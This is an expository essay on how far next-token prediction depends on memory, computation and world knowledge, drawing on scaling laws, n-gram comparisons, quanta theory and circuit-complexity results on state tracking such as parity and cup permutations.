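A simple example is a source that emits 990 random bits, repeats the first ten of them, and then starts again with new random bits. Every predictor is given its position in the cycle. A predictor with the last 990 bits as context can copy the ten repeated bits without error, but one with only the last 989 has to guess all ten, with a loss of one bit each. Averaged over the cycle of 1,000 tokens, its extra loss is 0.01 bits per token.

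The theorem's limit for this source is only slightly higher, at 0.01001 bits, because the past holds 9.9 bits of information about the future on average. So the limit can't be lowered much, which Sharan and colleagues show with a source of this kind. They also prove that some hidden Markov models with $n$ states need a window of at least some constant times $\log n/\varepsilon$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal.

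But no individual token matches the average of 0.01. The predictor does exactly as well as the ideal one on the 990 random bits, because nobody can predict them. On the ten bits that depend on the distant past, the ideal predictor makes no errors, while this one does no better than a coin flip. If those ten bits were the answer to a question, this predictor could only guess it. Similarly, the culprit's name in the detective novel is one word among 100,000, so failing to predict it barely changes the average. The next section covers how much of the loss on real text falls on such tokens.

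Sharan and colleagues similarly suggest that, for natural language, their theorem is "a kind of negative result" about using average error to train and judge models, since it gives too much credit for guessing words like "a" and "the". They propose giving more weight to less common tokens, or testing a model only at selected points, as a question-answering test does. They add that their proof might extend to reweighted measures, so reweighting wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

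### The size of the table

A lookup table needs a row for every possible window, so its size grows exponentially with window length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for 1,000-token windows would need about $10^{4699}$ rows. A 1,024-state hidden Markov model with the same vocabulary has about 52 million transition and emission probabilities. The predictor in the theorem is therefore simple only in that it does no reasoning.

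For hidden Markov models, Sharan and colleagues show that a learner can predict well by counting what followed each window of $\ell$ tokens in a single long text. With $d$ possible tokens, the text has to be about $d^{c\ell}$ tokens long, where $c$ is a constant. In principle, a learner with unlimited computing time would need far less text, roughly in proportion to the size of the model. The next question is whether an efficient learner could also predict well from that little text.

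In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can reduce the amount of data the table needs by more than a constant factor in the exponent, assuming certain logic puzzles are as hard as researchers conjecture. Sharan and colleagues construct sources that print a series of random characters, each of which secretly stands for 0 or 1. The source then prints several bits that record, with occasional errors, whether particular groups of those characters contain an odd or even number of ones. Predicting these bits improves accuracy a lot, but it requires working out the secret values. Under the conjecture, any efficient algorithm needs $d^{\Omega(\log n/\varepsilon)}$ tokens to get within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal. A second result, for small alphabets, assumes instead that learning parities from noisy examples is hard.

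The lower bounds apply to every efficient learner, so they don't show that learning the hidden state is the only practical alternative to the table. On these sources, a transformer couldn't learn to track the state from less data either.

Other sources have much simpler solutions. For the source that repeats ten bits, a full table would need $2^{990}$ rows, but a transformer could use an attention head that copies the bit from 990 places back. Such a head is neither a lookup table nor a model of anything behind the text. Sharan and colleagues suggest that a source may be easier to learn if a few corrupted tokens don't ruin the predictions. Their hard sources lack this property, because changing one character can flip a parity. Ordinary text probably has it to a large extent, since people can usually follow a page with several misprints.

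### What happens when the information keeps growing

The theorem is most useful when $I$ is small. If Hilberg's law holds at all lengths, $I$ is infinite for human text, so the bound $I/\ell$ is also infinite and guarantees nothing.

A weaker guarantee survives. The following calculation isn't in Sharan and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their proof and Hilberg's law. The middle of the proof needs just the information that the past gives about the next $\ell$ tokens. Under Hilberg's law this is about $A\ell^{\beta}$, so the average extra loss is at most

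$$\frac{A\ell^{\beta}}{\ell} = A\ell^{-(1-\beta)}$$

With $\beta$ = 0.7, the extra loss falls as the context length to the power −0.3, so halving the extra loss takes $2^{1/0.3}$, or about ten, times as much context. If $I$ were finite, doubling the context length would halve the limit.

Suppose a window of 1,000 tokens leaves an extra loss of 0.1 bits per token. The table compares a source whose $I$ is 100 bits with one that follows the power law.

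| Window (tokens) | Limit if $I$ is 100 bits | Extra loss under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.013 |

The figure of −0.3 is realistic. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimated the exponent from the losses of trained transformers in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They found 0.325 for simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At those rates, halving the extra loss takes about eight times the context for the stories and fourteen times for Wikipedia. They fitted the exponents to fairly short contexts, so the rates could change at longer contexts.

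So a short memory hurts prediction more on real text than the 1,024-state example suggests, and the effect never quite disappears, though it is small per token. In the table, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens saves 0.05 bits per token, which adds up to 5,000 bits over a novel of 100,000 tokens but would be easy to miss in an average.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context each prediction needs. They took tokens that a language model predicted correctly and confidently, hid the earlier text, and gradually revealed it until the model predicted the same token again. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, 75 to 80 per cent of these predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

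That is evidence for the short-memory view, but the test favours that view by selecting tokens the model got right, which tend to be easy ones, such as the end of a familiar phrase. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much context it takes to reproduce the model's whole distribution. This took more context, and under their stricter criterion many predictions needed a large part of the document. Distant text can raise the probability of the model's first choice from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the choice, and the loss depends on the probability.

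The experiment also gave the short window to a full language model. Ninety-six tokens can show who is speaking, what has just happened and what the speaker wants, and the model may use all of that. The experiment therefore tests whether prediction needs a long memory, not whether it needs an understanding of the situation. Testing for understanding would require giving the same window to a predictor that only counts token sequences.

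### How far counting goes

An n-gram model predicts a token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, using how often each continuation followed them in the training text. A 5-gram model uses the last four tokens. Longer contexts soon become impractical to tabulate. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes.

Liu and colleagues avoided the table by indexing the training text itself, so a computer can find every occurrence of a string in milliseconds. Their "∞-gram" model finds the longest ending of the current text that appears in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. They built it from 360 billion tokens, removed documents that overlapped too much with the test text, and counted a prediction as correct if the model assigned the actual next token a probability above one half.

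The ∞-gram correctly predicted 47 per cent of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as the rest of "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was much worse at predicting facts, such as the first token of a name.

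For a method with no notion of meaning, 47 per cent is impressive. But even with 360 billion tokens to search, the longest match for at least half the tokens was six tokens or fewer, far shorter than the theorem's 1,000-token windows.

Although the ∞-gram is right about half the time, its average loss is infinite. For more than half of all tokens, it found only one continuation in the training data and gave it a probability of 1. It was wrong in about a quarter of these cases, so roughly one token in eight got a probability of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the loss only after mixing the ∞-gram's predictions with those of a neural model. With a larger collection of 1.8 trillion tokens to search, the mixture lowered the loss of Llama 2 70B from 1.54 to 1.37 nats per token, so plain lookup evidently captures something that even a large network misses. But when Liu and colleagues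 used such mixtures to write text, the ∞-gram sometimes introduced completely irrelevant words, which disrupted the text that followed.

### Do transformers predict like n-gram models?

A network could also be doing something close to counting without anyone having built it that way. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a small transformer, trained on simple children's stories, with a set of 378 rules. Each rule looks at up to seven recent tokens and keeps some, drops others and treats others as blanks that any token can fill. It then predicts from the training-text counts for the resulting pattern. For example, after "Roxy loved to", the closest rule ignored which name it was, and both the rule and the transformer predicted "play". (The story continued with "climb".)

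For each token, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. That rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 78 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of the time in a similar test on Wikipedia.

| Predictor | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram (Liu and colleagues) | Human text | 29% |
| ∞-gram (Liu and colleagues) | Human text | 47% |
| ∞-gram, matches of 15 tokens or more | Human text | Over 75% |
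| Longest match of up to 7 tokens (Nguyen) | Transformer's first choice, children's stories | 57% |
| Best of 378 rules, picked afterwards (Nguyen) | Transformer's first choice, children's stories | 78% |
| Best rule, picked afterwards (Nguyen) | Transformer's first choice, Wikipedia | 68% |

Nguyen got the 78 per cent figure by choosing each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and with 378 rules to choose from, one will often agree. A fixed procedure that always used the longest match agreed only 57 per cent of the time. Most of the difficulty of prediction may lie in knowing which rule fits a given context, and Nguyen says that the rules describe the predictions without explaining them. He also thinks that leading language models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of writing a rhyming poem about mathematics.

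Language models most resemble simple heuristics early in training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the log-probabilities that 1,418 saved versions of language models gave to words in ordinary sentences. They used only a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At the best point in training, these three measures accounted for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then got worse, most of all for the largest models, around the time those models started to do well on standard tests, but after the first training steps it never fell below 50 per cent. The test words came from single sentences, so the models had little distant context to use, which probably made the fit better than it would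 be on whole documents.

Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because any good predictor will give "the" a high probability in many places and a rare word a low one. Its predictions will therefore correlate with simple counts whatever it computes. The variation that the counts don't explain is more informative, and in the largest models it was up to half the total.

### The same window, used differently

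*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of a short memory from those of a lack of computation. Das and colleagues compared many kinds of predictor on children's stories, giving each the same window of at most 31 tokens. Language models of different designs reached almost the same loss at each window length, so Das and colleagues take that loss to be close to the lowest possible for that length.

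Count-based methods, including the ∞-gram, and most other alternatives fell well short of the language models. Das and colleagues' model, the tree-gram, learns to combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree. It matched the language models with up to about seven tokens of context but fell behind deep transformers at longer contexts. Das and colleagues say better training might narrow the gap.

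I think this is the most informative result for premise 3. All these predictors had short memories, so the differences between them came from how they used the text available to them. A short window may be enough for a fairly low loss, but a predictor needs more than counting to use even that window well. The general reason, according to Cagnetta and colleagues, is that the number of possible contexts grows so fast with length that an n-gram model can't learn from them efficiently, whereas deep networks seem able to. Grammar and word meanings could account for much of the networks' advantage within 31 tokens, so that advantage doesn't show that they represent the situation in the story.

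Engineers also divide prediction between simple and more capable models. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts several tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports that large models accept far fewer tokens from n-gram models than from small neural networks, although n-gram drafts can still save time because they take so little compute. *The COUNT* (2026) feeds n-gram statistics into a transformer as an extra input, but keeps only the most frequent continuations, for which the counts are more reliable.

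*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a lookup memory for sequences of up to three tokens to a model with 27 billion parameters. The model did substantially better on tests of long-context ability than a comparable one without the memory, even when the two had reached the same training loss. Perhaps the lookup handled local patterns and left the other layers free to process distant text.

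## How much of the loss depends on knowledge of the world

A predictor can have a low average loss and still fail on the few tokens that depend on the plot of a novel or the answer to a question. But Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, that those tokens are what remains once a model has learned everything easier, so any further fall in the loss has to come from them.

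### The last bits

Branwen describes the loss, in bits per character, as falling through a series of rough levels during training. He offers the figures only as illustrations, based on watching small recurrent networks train.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every possible byte gets the same probability |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
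| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person, by Branwen's estimate |

As a language model improves, further reductions in its loss become smaller and harder to achieve. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss on this sentence. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Other mistakes are rarer still, such as a story calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. Branwen estimates that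 this adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

He concludes that "the last bits are deepest". To get from fairly good to human-level, a model has to handle causality, common sense and the schemes of a dozen people at a dinner party. He compares this to everyday life, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

Branwen calls the argument "logically impeccable" but also explains why it had never convinced him. It felt like a magic trick, because other methods can also solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. He thought there might not be enough text in existence to teach a model logic amid all the noise. Models might also be far too small, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

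GPT-3 changed his mind. He calculated that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30 per cent reduction would bring. But 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 cut it by only about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

### One token in ten thousand

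In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that more computing power would keep lowering the loss and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities, but questioned how soon those abilities would arrive. Most of them might lie in "the very last tiny sliver of loss", which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise without a vastly larger test set.

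Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some fact, and knowing the fact raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 1. The loss on that token falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the average loss falls by about 0.00007 nats per token.

The gain from the fact is tiny compared with the difference between models of different sizes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the losses of the Pythia models, a family of transformers. For all but the largest, the average loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.083, so doubling the parameters reduced it by 5.6 per cent. From a starting loss of 2 nats, that is a reduction of 0.11 nats, about 1,600 times the gain from the fact. Making the model 0.04 per cent larger would reduce the loss by as much as learning the fact.

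Sampling noise could easily hide the gain too. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, their average over 10 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats, fourteen times the gain. Testing two models on the same tokens removes much of this noise, because a hard token is usually hard for both. Even then, a difference of 0.00007 nats wouldn't show which skill had improved. But someone who knows which tokens depend on the fact can score only those, about a thousand of the 10 million. Their average loss falls from 0.69 nats to zero.

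Training can also pick up an effect that is hard to see in the average loss. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each parameter, is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. A model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has a probability of $p$, the contribution from that token pushes its score up with a strength of $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ the strength is 0.5, however rare such tokens are. In a batch of a million tokens, about a hundred depend on the fact, and they all push the model towards learning it. The other tokens affect the same parameters, but the effects unrelated to the fact partly cancel out.

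A thousand such rare facts, each affecting different tokens, would together reduce the loss by 0.07 nats per token, more than half the reduction from doubling the model's size described above.

A model may still not learn a rare skill. The hundred tokens help only if a small change toward the skill already improves the predictions, which is why a model can learn Base64 but not how to invert a hash. The model also has a limited number of parameters, and using them for one skill may leave too few for another.

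Nostalgebraist thought the shape of the loss would tend to make a model passable at everything before it became excellent at anything. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, so training tends to improve the model's worst predictions first. On this view, a bigger model makes the same mistakes less often, and few abilities appear suddenly.

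As evidence, nostalgebraist noted that BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. But BERT-Large was trained further on each task, whereas GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt, so the comparison may show mainly that prompts are a poor test of ability. nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the unfinished draft when publishing it, and added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, did include some sudden improvements.

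The draft also forecast that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. That was wrong, but the later models don't settle the argument about the last bits, because developers also train them on tasks other than predicting text.

### The constant in a scaling law

How much a model still has to learn depends on how far its loss is above the entropy of text. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many models, seem to offer an estimate of that entropy. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, discusses the form that researchers at DeepMind fitted for their Chinchilla model:

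$$L(N, D) = L_0 + A\,N^{-\gamma_N} + B\,D^{-\gamma_D}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $L_0$, the irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss $L_0$ can be higher than the entropy of text. Liu writes that it contains "at least" the average entropy of the next token. If no transformer ever learns to invert hashes, the resulting loss stays in $L_0$ at every model size. $L_0$ also includes the loss from not seeing what came before the context window.

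The fitted value can also be wrong in either direction, because it is an extrapolation. Suppose three models, each ten times as large as the last and all with ample data, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25 nats. The improvement halves each time, so the curve levels off at 2.00. If the third loss were 2.27 instead, the curve would level off at about 2.07. Changing one measurement by 0.02 nats therefore moves the constant by about 0.07, a thousand times the gain from the fact above. Early scaling laws had no constant, which amounts to setting $L_0$ to zero. The entropy of text can't be zero, and Liu says leaving out the constant also biased the exponents.

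A model whose loss is close to the fitted constant may still have a lot to learn about the world, because the constant is too high or because it includes things that models of that kind never learn.

### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues propose a theory of what a falling loss consists of. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the ones that text uses most often first. They also suppose that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum matters for a fraction $p_k$ of tokens:

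$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that token from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, so the exponent for parameters is $\alpha$. For data, suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum. The rarest quantum it can learn has a rank proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Dębowski derives the same two exponents from Zipf's law, with facts in place of skills. They roughly match the measurements for Chinchilla. Its exponent for parameters is 0.34, which implies 0.25 for data, and the measured value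 is 0.28.

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each input contained 100 bits and a signal identifying the task, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits, different for each task, contained an odd or even number of ones. The task frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha$ = 0.4, so the hundredth task came up about 630 times less often than the first. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss over all the tasks fell smoothly.

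On real text, the Pythia models' loss dropped sharply at a particular model size for some tokens, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any gradual curve could be a sum of small jumps. They also found that losses close to zero were by far the most common, and that most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Some of those tokens, such as arbitrary names, are presumably unpredictable, so they would add to the average loss however much a model learned.

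If the theory is right, Branwen's slogan needs correcting, because the last bits a model learns would be the rarest and not necessarily the deepest. A model might learn early that dropped glasses break, because this is useful in many stories, but it would learn an obscure footballer's middle name very late. It could therefore keep lowering its loss mostly by learning trivia, one of the possibilities that worried Branwen. Hilberg's law also suggests that text has an endless supply of specific facts to learn.

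A power law in the loss is weak evidence for quanta, because other mechanisms can produce one. Liu attributes it to the design of the network. A model has to represent far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other, causing an error inversely proportional to the network's width. Layers perform similar computations, so their errors average out, leaving an error inversely proportional to depth. If width and depth grow together, both errors fall as $N^{-1/3}$, with an exponent close to Chinchilla's 0.34. In this explanation, the exponent doesn't depend on how often text uses each skill, and a network can learn many features imperfectly at the same time, which is closer to nostalgebraist's picture of gradual improvement.

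Frequency may not be the only thing that determines the order in which models learn skills. Cagnetta and colleagues describe earlier work in which models use progressively longer contexts as their training data grows, so a model might still learn a common skill late if that skill depends on distant text.

### People as a benchmark

Branwen's target of 0.7 bits per character lies within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Shannon estimated from people's guesses. Branwen asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it predicted text as well as people do.

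In 2020 there was little direct evidence of how well people predict text. Branwen found one comparison using perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss in nats. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43 and people an estimated 12, or losses of about 3.8 and 2.5 nats. But he described the human figure as highly extrapolated, and the test used sentences in shuffled order, which removed any benefit from following a longer text. For another test, OpenAI gave a human perplexity of 1 to 2 without citing a source. Branwen's best guess was that GPT-3 still had about twice the error of a person.

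In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues measured how often people's first guess at the next token was right and, in a separate experiment, estimated people's perplexity. On both measures, people did worse than even fairly small models, including the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered.

This undermines human loss as a target, since those small models were much worse than people at answering questions and writing code. They could make up for poor understanding with better knowledge of how often each word occurs. If a model's loss is 0.02 nats lower than a person's on each of 99 ordinary tokens and 1 nat higher on the hundredth, where the answer depends on reasoning, the model still has the lower average loss. A person who follows a story perfectly may also have little idea whether the author will write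 "but" or "however", and even less practice at assigning a probability to each.

Nor is the target out of reach any longer. The figure of 0.71 bits per byte that served earlier as an upper bound on the entropy of text is a model's loss, and it is about the same as Branwen's figure for people, though on different text. (In English, a byte is usually one character.)

Branwen's question includes a stricter condition, that the model predicts as well as a person "for every string". A model that met this condition couldn't make up for poor predictions on strings that require reasoning by using word frequencies to predict other strings better. But we can't tell from an average loss whether a model meets it.

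### What average loss predicts

Among models trained in the same way, average loss predicts ability well. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than thirty models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same body of text, the same method of splitting it into tokens and the same type of network. On twelve tests in English and Chinese, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

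Scores on trivia and reading comprehension rose steadily as the loss fell. On school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, the models began to do better than chance only once their loss fell to about 2.2. This fits Branwen's idea that some abilities appear late, but it doesn't show that those abilities caused the fall in loss, since a model at that stage is improving at many other things too.

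The relationship between loss and performance is less useful for comparing models trained in different ways. Liu considers a low loss necessary for good performance but possibly not sufficient, and suggests that if two networks have the same loss, the wider one might store more facts and the deeper one might reason better.

Researchers can also forecast a model's test scores without using its loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores on twelve tests directly from the amount of computation used in training. For amounts up to 6.7 times larger than those used to fit the predictions, the average error was about two percentage points. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compounded.

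Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether averaging the loss over tokens discards useful information. They trained a network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tests from its scores early in training and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A standard formula that uses only the average loss was off by 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input.

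That comparison puts the average at a slight disadvantage, because the formula didn't use the early scores. Other versions of the network help separate the two effects. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about what happens next, the error was 0.92 points with the early scores alone, 1.79 with average probabilities added, and 0.51 with the probabilities of individual tokens added instead of the averages. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the three errors were almost the same, at 2.11, 2.08 and 2.02 points. So the losses on individual tokens can carry information about an ability that their average lacks, but how much they add depends on the ability.

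## Tasks that cannot be predicted without tracking state

For some artificial texts, it is easy to calculate how much of the loss depends on knowledge of the world, though nobody knows exactly how much does for ordinary text. Suppose a text describes a series of changes to something and then states the result. A predictor that hasn't worked out the result can only guess it, and there are theorems about how much memory or computation it takes to do better than guessing.

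### How many pasts a reader must tell apart

The standard mathematical model of state tracking is the finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. It starts in a fixed state and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol together determine the next state. Some states count as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol.

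In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out how many states such a machine needs. Let $L$ be the set of strings it should accept. Two pasts $u$ and $v$ belong to the same class if they allow exactly the same continuations:

$$u \sim v \iff \text{for every } w,\ (uw \in L \Leftrightarrow vw \in L)$$

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for $L$ has one state for each class, and if there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton recognizes $L$. The classes are like causal states, except that they depend only on which continuations are possible, not on how probable they are.

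The theorem also gives a lower bound on the memory of any system that reads one token at a time and keeps no other record of the past. If two pasts from different classes left the system in the same memory state, it would treat any given continuation the same way after both. But some continuation is possible after one past and impossible after the other, so the system would get one of the two cases wrong. It therefore needs a different memory state for each class, and $N$ classes require at least $\log_2 N$ bits.

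### Parity and cups

Suppose each text is a string of random bits followed by a question mark and the word "even" or "odd", depending on the number of ones. Before the question mark, every past belongs to one of two classes, those with an even number of ones so far and those with an odd number, so a predictor needs only one bit of memory to track the class. A predictor that does so gives the correct last word a probability of 1, while one that doesn't can do no better than 1/2, which adds one bit to its loss.

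Partial knowledge doesn't help here. A predictor that knows 999 of the 1,000 bits still has to guess, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing that about 500 of the bits were ones is practically useless too.

A larger example has five cups, labelled A to E, in a row. Each line of text describes a random rearrangement of all five, such as "move the first cup to the end", and the last line gives the final order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a system that reads one line at a time needs at least $\log_2 120$, or about 6.9, bits of memory. With only six bits, it has 64 memory settings and can give at most 64 different answers, so it gets the complete order right at most 64/120, or about 53 per cent, of the time.

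A predictor that hasn't tracked the cups loses 2.32 bits on the first cup in the answer, 2 on the second, 1.58 on the third, 1 on the fourth and none on the last, which must be the cup that's left, for a total of 6.9 bits. It can use parity as a partial shortcut. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-cup swaps, and the parity of the whole sequence follows from the parities of the lines. Knowing this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders and saves one bit. This bit is saved at the fourth cup, because parity doesn't help predict the first three but determines the order of the last two once those three are known.

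So premise 2 can be proved for these texts, and we can calculate exactly how much worse prediction is without knowing the state. The memory bound, however, applies only to systems that read one token at a time and discard the text. A transformer can look back at the text, so it could wait until the final line to work out the order of the cups from the whole list.

### Doing the steps in parallel

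A computer can work out the order in fewer steps than there are lines. Two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so it can combine lines 1 and 2 at the same time as lines 3 and 4, then combine the results, and so on. A list of 1,024 lines takes ten rounds. A transformer also processes all positions at once, but it has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list requires more rounds than it can perform. Whether a different method could work with a fixed number of layers is a question about circuits.

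A circuit is a network of simple logical gates arranged in layers. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve using the same number of layers for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), these circuits can use majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if most of them are 1s.

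Parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. With five bits, one layer of gates can check whether there are at least one, two, three, four and five ones. The number of ones is odd if it is at least one but not at least two, at least three but not at least four, or five. The next layers test for these cases and combine the results. A longer string needs more gates but no more layers.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) explains that the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows only gates with two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Combining rearrangements in pairs meets these limits, so the cup problem is in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

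In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking the cups is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, because a sequence of rearrangements can simulate any circuit in that class. To simulate an AND gate, the sequence performs a rearrangement *a*, then another one *b*, then undoes *a*, then undoes *b*. Performing *a* means that the first input is true, and performing *b* means that the second is. If *a* and its undoing are left out, or *b* and its undoing, every cup ends up where it started. If both are performed, and have been chosen well, every cup moves. Adding one more fixed rearrangement gives NOT, and any circuit can be built from AND and NOT. Each layer of the circuit makes the sequence at most about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a sequence of manageable length.

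This needs at least five cups. With four or fewer, if you keep building such sequences out of earlier ones, you soon get only sequences that leave every cup in place. Mathematicians call these smaller groups of rearrangements soluble.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers can't solve problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if they have a fixed number of layers and their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length. So if a transformer of this kind could track five cups through a list of any length, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would be the same class. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) builds on Merrill and Sabharwal's result.

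Most researchers think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it (*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, 2026). The state-tracking benchmark released in November 2026 still treats the separation as an assumption. AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

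Even if the conjecture is true, it has limited bearing on actual models, because it concerns lists of unlimited length and every model has a limited context window. Combining 64,000 rearrangements in pairs takes sixteen rounds, and large models have far more layers than that. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2025) similarly argued that asymptotic results are hard to match with real networks when even a "shallow" one has hundreds of layers. Circuit theory alone therefore doesn't explain the failure when a large model loses track of five cups after a few hundred moves.

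### Shortcuts that transformers learn

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, asked how few layers a transformer needs to imitate an automaton over $T$ steps. They call any solution with far fewer than $T$ layers a shortcut, and proved that shortcuts always exist:

- For every finite automaton, a number of layers proportional to $\log T$ is enough. The construction combines steps in pairs, as described above.
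- If the automaton is soluble, which covers parity and four cups, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with $T$ at all. It depends only on the number of states.
- For someone walking back and forth along a corridor with a wall at each end, two attention layers are enough, however long the corridor or the walk.

For five cups, a fixed number of layers would again require $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ to be equal.

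Transformers also learned shortcuts through ordinary training. Shallow transformers imitated many kinds of automaton almost perfectly on test strings like those in training, but their solutions were brittle. Those that had learned parity did badly on longer strings and on strings with a different proportion of ones, while an LSTM, which updates its memory one symbol at a time, remained accurate on both.

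A parity shortcut could fail like this if a network adds up the ones and then converts the total into "even" or "odd". If the training strings have 40 random bits, nearly all the totals lie between 10 and 30, so the network gets almost no training signal for a total of 35. The LSTM only has to learn that a one flips its state and a zero doesn't, and that rule works for any string. Both networks can have almost the same loss on the training distribution, so the loss doesn't show which method a network has learned.

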